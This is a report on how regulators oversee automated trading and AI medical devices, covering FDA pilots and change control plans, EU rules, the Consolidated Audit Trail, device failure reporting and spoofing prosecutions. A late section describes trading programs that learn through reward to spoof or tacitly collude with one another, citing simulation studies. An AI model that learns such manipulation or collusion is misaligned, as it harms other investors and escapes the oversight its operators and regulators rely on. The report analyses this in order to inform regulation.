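FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two kinds of test. In the first, staff re-examined software submissions that the agency had already reviewed and considered whether a company appraisal could replace some of the paperwork. In the second, they prepared mock Pre-Cert applications for products going through De Novo review and compared the two. Every real product still went through normal review.

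The FDA learned a lot from the appraisals about how software companies work. Staff identified 250 measures that companies used to track their own performance and sorted them into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). They also found that reviewers needed either a simple statement that a company had passed or a detailed report, because summaries of intermediate length raised more questions than they answered.

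The law limited what the pilot could do. The FDA could not make companies provide more information than the statute already required. The nine participating companies volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare. The agency could also formally try the new approach only on De Novo products, of which there were few. A De Novo decision creates a category with its own requirements, which then apply to any equivalent device from any company. If the FDA had written special terms for a company it trusted, competitors it had never appraised could have used them too.

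In September 2022 the FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot and concluded that the program was impractical without new legislation. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported that a device industry group had argued much earlier that the agency needed permission from Congress. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's device compliance office, still thinks the idea deserves another attempt with more support from Congress (*Digital Health Precertification*). In 2024 GAO recommended that the FDA identify exactly which new powers it needs to oversee AI devices.

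Lack of legal power only partly explains the result of the Pre-Cert pilot. The early company appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their findings were too vague to support decisions about products. The FDA also concluded that a company appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it had not yet worked out which low-risk devices could safely go without their own review. New legislation would have let the agency run a proper trial of Pre-Cert, but the pilot gave little evidence that good companies reliably make good products. In algorithmic trading, Knight Capital had also passed its own compliance review before its router failed.

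### Approving changes in advance

The predetermined change control plan, which the FDA proposed in 2019 and Congress authorised in 2022, keeps the review of individual products. The agency published draft guidance for AI in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same basic contents, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) summarises. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts of a plan in detail:

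| Part | What the company must set out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it may happen, and whether it applies everywhere or only at certain sites |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain the program, test it against fixed criteria and release the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will reduce the risks |

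The FDA recommends that companies list only a small number of specific changes they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy and making the program work with another brand of scanner. A change must keep the device within its intended use.

One of the agency's examples is an intensive-care program that sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The guidance leaves the figures blank, so those here are invented. The original program catches 90% of unstable patients, and 20% of its alarms are false. The plan allows the company to retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of unstable patients it catches falls no more than two percentage points below the original 90%.

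The company retrains the program, which now catches 89.5% of unstable patients and has a false alarm rate of 14%. If the test was large enough to rule out a true detection rate below 88%, and the drop in false alarms is statistically significant, the company can release the update without asking the FDA. It must keep records of the change, and it should update the instructions and tell users.

Suppose the company then discovers that the retrained program can predict instability before it begins. This could be more useful than the original alarm, but the plan did not include this use or any method for testing it, so the company needs a new submission before it can sell the program for that purpose.

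A planned change can also require a new submission if the company doesn't follow the method in its plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a company needs one because it retrained software that recommends ventilator settings but had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan.

In the intensive care example, the company must compare each update with the original program rather than with the previous update, so the program cannot lose two points every time. Similarly, Congress requires a competitor that uses the alarm program as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, unless a later submission has cleared the updated one. Ordinary chains of 510(k) devices have no such fixed starting point.

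The weakness is that the company runs and judges the tests itself. The FDA approves the method beforehand, but it does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, even if the company later submits the device for another reason. A company that departs from its plan will generally be selling the device illegally, but the FDA can go to court to seize the product or stop its sale only if it finds out.

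The agency will also consider plans for software that updates itself or adapts differently to each hospital. It suggests that companies limit how far automatic updates can go. When software adapts locally, a test at one hospital may reveal little about the version in use at another.

Some companies have used their plans. Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, received De Novo authorisation with a plan, and its maker later retrained the model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The company kept each patient's data in only one of the sets it used for training and testing, so that it would not test the program on patients whose data had been used to train it. It also had to show that the update was no worse than the earlier version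 for particular groups of patients.

Most AI-enabled devices still have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Almarie and colleagues found plans in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. That figure counts plans the FDA approved, and far fewer companies may have changed a product under one. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a study covering 2023 to 2025, which also found that most manufacturers did not use plans. The researchers, led by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis, called this a missed opportunity.

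The 2024 figure is an early measure, because the FDA issued its final guidance only that December, after companies had submitted nearly all of that year's devices. Uncertainty about what the FDA wanted may have deterred some companies. Others may have had no changes in mind, or none they could describe precisely enough a year or two ahead. Experience won't solve this last problem, because a plan cannot cover an improvement nobody has thought of yet. Some in the industry wanted the FDA to exempt certain radiology programs from 510(k) altogether instead, but it denied the request.

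### Europe's higher classes and later deadlines

The European Union tried to strengthen review by moving software into higher risk classes. Under its older rules, much medical software was in Class I, where manufacturers could certify their own products. Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets the class by the harm a wrong decision could cause.

| Purpose of the software | Class |
|---|---|
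| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger |
| Other medical software | I |

Software in Class IIa or above needs a certificate from a private notified body. A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any participating country, and the other countries will recognise its certificate (Muehlematter, 2021). A company therefore has some freedom to look for the quickest or least demanding certifier, which it could not do with the FDA.

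Rule 11 does not depend on a predicate, so a company cannot get a lower class by pointing to a similar older product. But the rule has been slow to take full effect. The EU postponed the regulation's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. There were also too few notified bodies to certify all the products that needed it. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older products to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. If its maker met certain conditions, software that Rule 11 moves out of Class I has until December 2028, more than eleven years after the EU adopted the rule.

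One of those conditions is that the maker does not significantly change the product's design or purpose. A company can therefore keep an old program on the market under the old rules for years, but may lose that right if it makes a major improvement. The transition gives companies a reason not to change their software, which is the problem American change control plans are meant to solve.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds a second set of duties. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The duties include managing risks, using suitable training data, keeping logs and allowing human oversight. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts this general law with the American approach, which leaves regulation of AI to the agency for each sector. As with a change control plan, a manufacturer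 can describe future changes to a learning system in its first assessment. Those changes then do not count as substantial modifications, which would require a new assessment.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. The next month it proposed broader changes to device law, which would return some software to lower classes and stop most of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. The Commission could then add AI requirements through device law. A program that returns to Class I no longer needs a notified body, so it no longer meets the AI Act's test for a high-risk device.

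## What regulators can see once systems are in use

US regulators rely on two collections of data to see how systems behave after several years of use, because neither a broker's order limits nor the FDA's review of a new program can show this. The Consolidated Audit Trail records every order for shares and options, including the vast majority that cause no trouble, while the FDA's database of adverse events contains only the cases that someone noticed and reported.

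### Why the Flash Crash took months to reconstruct

SEC and CFTC staff published their account of the Flash Crash 21 weeks after it happened. They had no combined record of orders across the share markets. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC and the exchanges had for decades sent brokers paper questionnaires known as blue sheets. An electronic version followed in the late 1980s, but it lists only completed trades, so it leaves out most of what high-frequency firms do, since they cancel most of their orders.

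Separate audit trails recorded orders, but each covered only part of the market. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to build one for Nasdaq shares, and a settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build another. A broker might split one order among several markets and combine another with orders from other customers. In the Federal Register's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which explains its new rule, the SEC concluded that following an order from start to finish was impractical. The records also often didn't identify the customer, so two orders from the same fund through different brokers could look unrelated.

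Staff could try to merge the sources, but they first had to convert them to a common format, and some sources had no shared field for matching records.

### Fourteen years of construction

The SEC proposed a remedy on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for a surveillance database and then run the database, so the markets under surveillance had to agree among themselves on how to build it.

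The SEC approved the plan from the exchanges and FINRA in November 2016. They first hired Thesys Technologies to build the database, then replaced it in 2019 with a FINRA subsidiary. The SEC's official history of the project, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*, lists public statements on its status in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020, under a five-phase schedule that the SEC approved that April. By September 2021 the data were reliable enough for FINRA to retire its older audit trail. Customer records were in place by May 2024, and on 15 July the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was complete.

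In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 came to more than $248 million. SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained that costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the database took in 154 trillion in 2024. Options account for some of this growth, as the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Each record cost less than expected, because the volume was more than ten times the forecast while the budget was more than four times the estimate. After some cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

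### What the database records

The pension fund's order to sell 500,000 shares shows how the audit trail works.

1. The broker reports receiving the order and gives it an identifier.
2. The broker's program creates a child order for 300 shares and sends it to an exchange. The broker reports this too, with a second identifier linked to the first.
3. The exchange reports that the child order arrived, that 200 shares traded, and that the program cancelled the other 100.
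4. The FINRA subsidiary matches the identifiers and joins the reports into one history, running from the fund's instruction to the last trade or cancellation.

The database also assigns each customer a code. If the fund sells more shares through a second broker, both sets of orders carry the same code, so regulators can look at them together. The electronic blue sheets are still in use because they hold some information the newer database does not.

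| What an investigator might want to know | Consolidated Audit Trail | Electronic blue sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders the program sent and cancelled | Yes | No, completed trades only |
| Whether the customer also used another broker | Yes, through the customer code | Only by asking each broker |
| The customer's name | No | Yes |
| Whether the customer traded futures | No | No |
| Why the program acted as it did | No | No |

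The last two gaps matter most for automated trading. The Flash Crash began with a large sale of E-mini futures, which the database still does not cover. The CFTC has its own records of futures accounts, but to follow one trader through both markets, an investigator would have to match those accounts to customer codes in the share database, probably with help from brokers.

The database holds orders but not the code, settings or market data that produced them. If it had existed when Knight Capital's router failed in 2012, regulators could have seen the flood of child orders, but they would still have had to ask Knight what caused it.

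### Privacy, funding and the plan for an SEC takeover

The 2016 plan called for collecting individual investors' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. Critics objected that this would let the government watch people who were not suspected of anything, and that hackers would want the data. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall.

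The SEC gave way on collecting customer data in stages. In March 2020, before brokers had begun to report, it dropped the most sensitive items. In February 2025, about nine months after the customer records were complete, it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer details they had already collected.

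This removed most of the privacy risk but made investigators' work moderately harder. They can still see that customer 123 placed a suspicious series of orders at three brokers, but they must ask a broker who customer 123 is. That delay could matter in a fast-moving fraud, but it matters much less for studying how a market changes over several years, which rarely requires anyone's name.

The funding has been harder to settle. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to pay for the database, in a case brought by the American Securities Association. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) approved a revised arrangement on 16 March, and the association challenged it within days. Plaintiffs in a separate class action in Texas dispute the SEC's authority to require the database at all.

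Control of the system is also in dispute. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs it, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. FINRA complained in October 2025 that four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the database itself. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system from the federal budget. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. FINRA, Nasdaq, the exchange group Cboe and the trading firm Citadel supported funding by Congress when the SEC asked for views in April, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

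They have an obvious interest in having taxpayers pay for the database, but the proposal would also stop the exchanges from voting on their own surveillance. The drawback is that a future Congress could weaken the database just by underfunding it. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the funding before it takes control, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

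The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Two firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a fast program to react several times. Regulators might be unable to tell which of two firms acted first.

### How a device failure reaches the FDA

The FDA has no equivalent record of what medical software does each day. Under rules dating from 1995, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must send it reports of certain failures. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five if it needs to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Doctors and patients can send reports voluntarily.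 The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k), an average of little more than one per device. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

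These two products may not be the most dangerous, since their makers may just be more careful about reporting. MAUDE also does not show how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A hundred reports would be far more alarming for a product that hospitals had used a thousand times than for one they had used ten million times.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without locations, the FDA would struggle to spot a program that fails only at certain hospitals.

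Other reports were misleading. Only two recorded a death, both involving users of the glucose monitor, and the details indicated that the device was not responsible for either. In another case, a patient received a reassuring result from a heart analysis and later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues had expected companies to underreport when responsibility was unclear, but this company seems to have overreported.

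### Why a wrong answer seldom produces a report

Reporting works best when a user can see the failure. Users of one hospital monitoring system found that it had not sent emergency alerts to the right people. There were only two such reports, but each described a clear malfunction that could kill someone if it happened again.

A wrong diagnosis is much harder to recognise. Suppose a program fails to mark a small tumour on a chest scan, the radiologist misses it too, and a different hospital finds it 14 months later. The FDA would hear about this only if someone looked up the old scan, noticed that the tumour was visible, found out that the first hospital had used the program, decided that the miss was a malfunction rather than one of the errors that every such program makes, and reported it to the manufacturer or the FDA. Few busy doctors have a reason to do all of this.

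Some errors can be seen only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for someone who turns out to be healthy. The estimate may still be sound, because one in five patients given an 80% chance should be healthy. But if the program gives 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. No individual report could reveal this, even if doctors reported every surprise.

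Doctors may also start ignoring a program that isn't useful. If an emergency department ignores its triage software because the advice is poor, no malfunction injures anyone, so nobody has to file a report. The hospital may keep paying for the software, and other hospitals may keep buying it.

Performance can also decline without any change to the program. The patients may change, as when a hospital starts treating many more older people than the developers had in their data. Or the link between symptoms and disease may change, so a pattern that used to indicate one illness now often indicates another. Researchers call the first problem covariate shift and the second concept drift. Neither counts as an adverse event under the FDA's rules.

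### What recalls reveal

A company recalls a device when it has to correct the device or remove it from the market. For software, the correction may be an update. Recalls are a second source of information about failures, including some that never appear in adverse-event reports.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Their study, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. They found 182 events, involving 60 devices (6.3%). The manufacturers gave these causes for most of them:

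| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delayed or lost function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Wrong outputs were the most common reason for a recall, which is some evidence that companies find and correct them. But 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years.

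Recalls tended to come early, with 43% happening within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This may partly reflect how new many AI devices were, since they had not been in use long enough to have a late recall. Lee and colleagues also estimated the timing of first recalls using a method that allows for this. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly risk therefore fell by more than half after the first year.

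This pattern suggests that most recalls are for faults that were present from the start. If recalls also caught programs that gradually became less accurate, they should become more common as devices age. But a program may become less accurate without being recalled, so the figures can't rule out such a decline.

The study also found that, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead companies to launch devices hastily. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle complaints.

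A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's figures. Ren and colleagues later reported a lower count, finding recalls for 43 of 903 devices using a slightly earlier cut-off date.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports on the 43 recalled devices and found none for 22 of them. Matching products by name probably missed some reports, but the result suggests that companies often learn of faults in other ways, such as their own testing or complaints that don't meet the reporting threshold. In those cases, the FDA hears about the problem after the company has already decided to act.

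In the same data, companies had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that included hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software has no battery or other parts that can break, so it may well be safer. But a broken part is easier to notice than a program that misses slightly more tumours than it used to.

### Whether either regulator could detect a slow decline

Suppose the program finds 90% of tumours when the FDA clears it, then loses two percentage points a year as hospitals buy new scanners. A hospital with 200 tumour patients a year would expect the program to miss 20 of them at first. Chance would typically move that number by about 4 in either direction (the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2). If the program missed 24 the next year, the hospital could easily attribute the increase to chance.

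Fifty such hospitals together would have 10,000 patients and expect 1,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 30. The same decline would produce 1,200 misses, far too many to be chance. A regulator with pooled results could therefore detect within a year a decline that no single hospital could be sure of. It would need to know how many scans the program had read and which patients turned out to have tumours. MAUDE contains neither, and more reports of the kind it already collects would not supply them.

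Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly report on how their program is performing, whether they have retrained it and whether hospitals have started to use it in new ways. These reports would help most when the manufacturer knows about a change, but Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital's patients may change without the manufacturer finding out. They also suggest a label, like those on food, that describes the patients on whom the company tested the program. A hospital could learn from the label that its own patients are different, but not that the program's accuracy had fallen since testing.

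In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for the best ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, with comments due that December. Congress then ordered the agency to assess its powers to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them. The agency had to report any changes it needs within 90 days of the FDA's 2026 funding law. The Congressional Research Service described this order in June 2026 but didn't mention a finished report. People who want closer monitoring disagree about whether the FDA needs new powers to do it.

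The SEC is in a better position because the Consolidated Audit Trail holds ordinary orders as well as disastrous ones. If the cost of trading rose by a twentieth of a cent per share each year, the agency's economists could measure the increase by comparing each trade with the best prices available at that moment. They would have to match those prices to the orders themselves, because in 2025 the SEC waived the requirement that the database link them, to cut costs.

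They would have more trouble finding the cause. Programs that had learned not to compete with each other would leave wider gaps between buying and selling prices, but so would honest market makers in a riskier market. The SEC would also have to decide to look, because a slow rise in trading costs, unlike a crash, doesn't make people search the records the same day. It is noticed only if someone has chosen a measure and followed it for years.

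## Penalties, intent and responsibility

To punish a trader for manipulating a market, US authorities usually have to prove what the trader meant to do. Order records can show that a program placed 10,000 orders and cancelled nearly all of them, but that alone is not an offence, since honest high-frequency firms do the same every day. By contrast, a broker can break the Market Access Rule without meaning any harm, as Knight Capital did.

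### Fake orders and the 2010 ban

Spoofing means placing orders with a plan to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. In an invented example, the best price to buy corn futures is $3.05 a bushel, and a trader wants five contracts at $3.04. The trader places a real order to buy five at that price, then adds fake orders to sell 200.

| Orders waiting | Before the fake orders | With the fake orders |
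|---|---|---|
| To sell at $3.06 | 40 contracts | 140 contracts |
| To sell at $3.05 | 30 contracts | 130 contracts |
| To buy at $3.04 | 35 contracts, including the trader's 5 | 35 contracts |
| To buy at $3.03 | 40 contracts | 40 contracts |

At first the two sides roughly balance, with 70 contracts for sale and buyers for 75. After the fake orders arrive, 270 contracts seem to be for sale. Other traders' programs predict that the price will fall and quickly sell at $3.04, which fills the real order. The trader cancels the fake orders, then does the same in reverse to sell the five contracts at $3.05. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the gain is only $250, but a program can repeat the trick thousands of times.

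Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The statute defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors must therefore prove that the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order, but not that the order moved the price. A trader who cancels because news has arrived commits no offence. Neither does one who uses a stop-loss order, which sells only if the price falls to a set level, because the trader wants the sale to happen if the price reaches that level.

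### How a program's design proved intent

Michael Coscia, the founder of Panther Energy Trading, was the first person convicted under the spoofing ban, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017). The appeal court's opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), sets out the evidence.

Coscia hired a programmer to write two trading programs and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper trading, a program offered to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's units), slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and someone bought the five contracts. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts at successively lower prices, all above its bid, until someone sold to it. The round took about two-thirds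 of a second and earned the smallest price difference the exchange allowed. Over the ten weeks Coscia made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that the large orders were real because anyone could trade against them, and some people did. He added that high-frequency traders cancelled 98% of their orders, so his cancellations were no different from everyone else's. The best answer is that his program was designed to cancel the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), once the small order had traded, or as soon as someone traded against part of a large order. A trader who wants to buy 50 contracts has no reason to cancel the order when someone starts selling to him.

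The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The trading records fitted this description. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, whereas 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

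### Sarao, JPMorgan and the cost of getting caught

Navinder Sarao traded on the Chicago exchange from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. He was arrested in April 2015, five years after the Flash Crash, on charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The plea did not settle what caused the crash. Sarao made nearly $1 million on the day of the crash, according to The London Economic, a small part of the alleged total.

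Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Fraud, Spoofing* puts that total at $40 million, of which Sarao agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. Fortune (2016) reported that the CFTC sought more than $38 million and a permanent trading ban. In January 2020 the judge ordered a year of home detention and no jail time beyond the four months Sarao had already served. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them so much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

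When Sarao was arrested, investigators knew little about cheating in electronic markets, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. He showed them home videos of trading sessions and taught them what to look for in the order book. The government then reprogrammed its detection software, and prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people.

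In the largest case, fifteen JPMorgan traders spoofed over eight years, placing hundreds of thousands of fake orders in precious metals and US government bond futures, according to *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case* (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020). The heads of both trading desks took part. The CFTC (2020) ordered the bank to pay $920.2 million: $311.7 million to compensate victims, $172.0 million in surrendered gains and a $436.4 million penalty.

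| Case | Gain from spoofing | Loss to others | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | $1.4 million | One firm put its own loss in the "low hundreds of thousands" of dollars | Three years in prison |
| Sarao | $12.9 million forfeited; $40 million alleged | Disputed | Four months in jail and a year of home detention; the CFTC sought over $38 million |
| JPMorgan | $172 million | $312 million | $920 million, including repayment of the gain and the losses |

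Although JPMorgan paid more than five times what it gained, a bank that cared only about money would still expect to profit from such a scheme if it thought the chance of getting caught was below about 19% (172 ÷ 920). The threat of prison for individual traders adds a deterrent that this calculation leaves out. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected an argument by three former JPMorgan traders that spoofing was not fraud, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

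### Strategies that nobody designed

Coscia's intent was easy to prove because he had described the scheme to a programmer, who wrote it into the code. A firm can now train a program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. If the only reward is profit, the program might learn that large, quickly cancelled orders help its small orders to trade. No one would have asked for a decoy or written a rule to cancel the orders. Prosecutors could still have a case if they could prove that someone at the firm noticed the pattern and the firm kept using the program.

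Collusion is harder still. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few speculators have information about an asset's value and other investors trade for unrelated reasons. A speculator who knows the asset is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but large purchases raise the price and reveal the information. If all the speculators hold back, they can all earn more. In a competitive market they don't hold back, because each one can gain by buying a little more than the rest.

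The researchers replaced these speculators with programs. Yang (2025), in discussion slides with the same title as the paper, describes the method as Q-learning in an endlessly repeated trading game. A Q-learning program estimates how much profit each action brings in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates from the results. Without any agreement or communication, the programs learned to restrain their trading and earned more than they would have under competition.

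Dou and colleagues found two ways this happened. Where random trading was low and many investors paid little attention to information about the asset's value, the programs learned to punish each other. Each held back while prices behaved as expected, but traded aggressively after a price that suggested another program had stopped cooperating. Under other conditions, the cause was a shared learning error, which they call over-pruning. A program that traded heavily and lost money through bad luck stopped trading heavily too soon, so it never learned that heavy trading was more profitable on average. Since all the programs learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

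Dou and colleagues conclude that prices can become less informative and trading can become harder. The second mechanism is more worrying for regulators because it persists even when prices are highly efficient and involves nothing resembling a threat. US law against price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors, which these programs don't have. The spoofing ban doesn't help either, since their orders are meant to be filled.

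Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion. He asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection to the word is fair, and a defence lawyer would argue roughly the same thing. But other investors would lose the same amount whatever the behaviour was called.

A better reason for doubt is that these are simulations, and real markets contain many kinds of traders who join and leave. Similar results have appeared in other simulated markets, though. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites Cont and Xiong, who found that competing market makers learned to keep a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that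 agents trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may share their errors. In that case, adding traders would not necessarily make a market more competitive.

The time programs need to learn to collude also matters. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two identical firms setting prices for goods and found that their programs could learn to collude within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made even a single price cut unprofitable. Completing 50,000 periods would take 137 years at one decision a day but 14 hours at one a second, so programs get far more practice in fast markets.

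### Holding firms to a duty of supervision

Regulators can avoid the question of intent by asking whether a firm supervised its systems properly. The CFTC did this alongside its spoofing case against JPMorgan. Without relying on the managers' intent, it found that the bank's brokerage arm had failed to stop the misconduct despite internal alerts, questions from the exchange and the CFTC, and allegations from one of the bank's traders.

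The CFTC has also punished poor supervision without alleging fraud or harm to customers. In 2025 it fined a swap dealer and affiliated brokers $5 million for failing to maintain effective trade surveillance, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Touts Results of "Enforcement Sprint"*. Mondaq reported that the firm's surveillance program came from an outside supplier and produced many false alerts. The owner of a trading program that learned to spoof could face a similar duty, because the owner can search the program's orders for a known pattern.

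Supervision is less promising against learned collusion, because each firm sees only its own program and the collusion arises from how several programs respond to each other. A regulator could require firms to test a learning program against copies of itself and compare its profits with those expected under competition. That would catch some cases, but a program might behave differently against competitors' programs.

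The CFTC has become less willing to bring supervision cases. Under an advisory from April 2025, staff refer a supervision failure to the enforcement division only if it is "material". The law firm Paul Weiss lists three criteria: especially egregious or prolonged weaknesses, knowing and wilful misconduct by management, or a long failure to make progress on repairs. The second makes intent relevant again, so a firm that honestly overlooked what its program had learned might only have to correct the problem.

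### Medical software and kickback law

Device law depends less on motive. A company that sells a device without the required review breaks the law even if it believes the product helps people. But the FDA has often used enforcement discretion for software, so a company that breaks the law may face no consequence. The FDA warned WHOOP about its blood pressure feature in 2025, then closed the case after loosening its policy. Hospitals were also still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model nearly three years after FDA guidance described sepsis alarms as devices.

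These examples show that a product may stay in use even after the FDA has clearly stated its view, though they don't measure how often the agency acts against unauthorised software. When the agency announces that it will not enforce a requirement, makers also have less reason to fear a penalty if a product it has tolerated gradually proves harmful.

The authorities used different laws against Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts about a patient's care as they used the record. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

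The government alleged that Practice Fusion had similar arrangements for thirteen other alerts. Drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, decided which patients would trigger it, and sometimes wrote its text. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, and each prescription would have looked like an ordinary medical decision.

In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25.4 million (about 25 times the opioid payment) and about $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Some of the civil claims were unrelated to opioids. In those, the government alleged that the company had hidden missing features from the body that certified its software, causing doctors to make false claims for federal incentive payments. The criminal settlement also requires an independent organisation to approve any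 sponsored alert before doctors see it.

The criminal charges rested on the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids payments meant to influence purchases under federal health programmes. Prosecutors had to prove the payment and its purpose, but they did not need to establish under device law whether the alert was safe. If no one had paid for the alert, it could have caused the same prescriptions, but prosecutors would have had no kickback case. They would also have none against a program that learned to favour a drug because its training data came from doctors who over-prescribed it.

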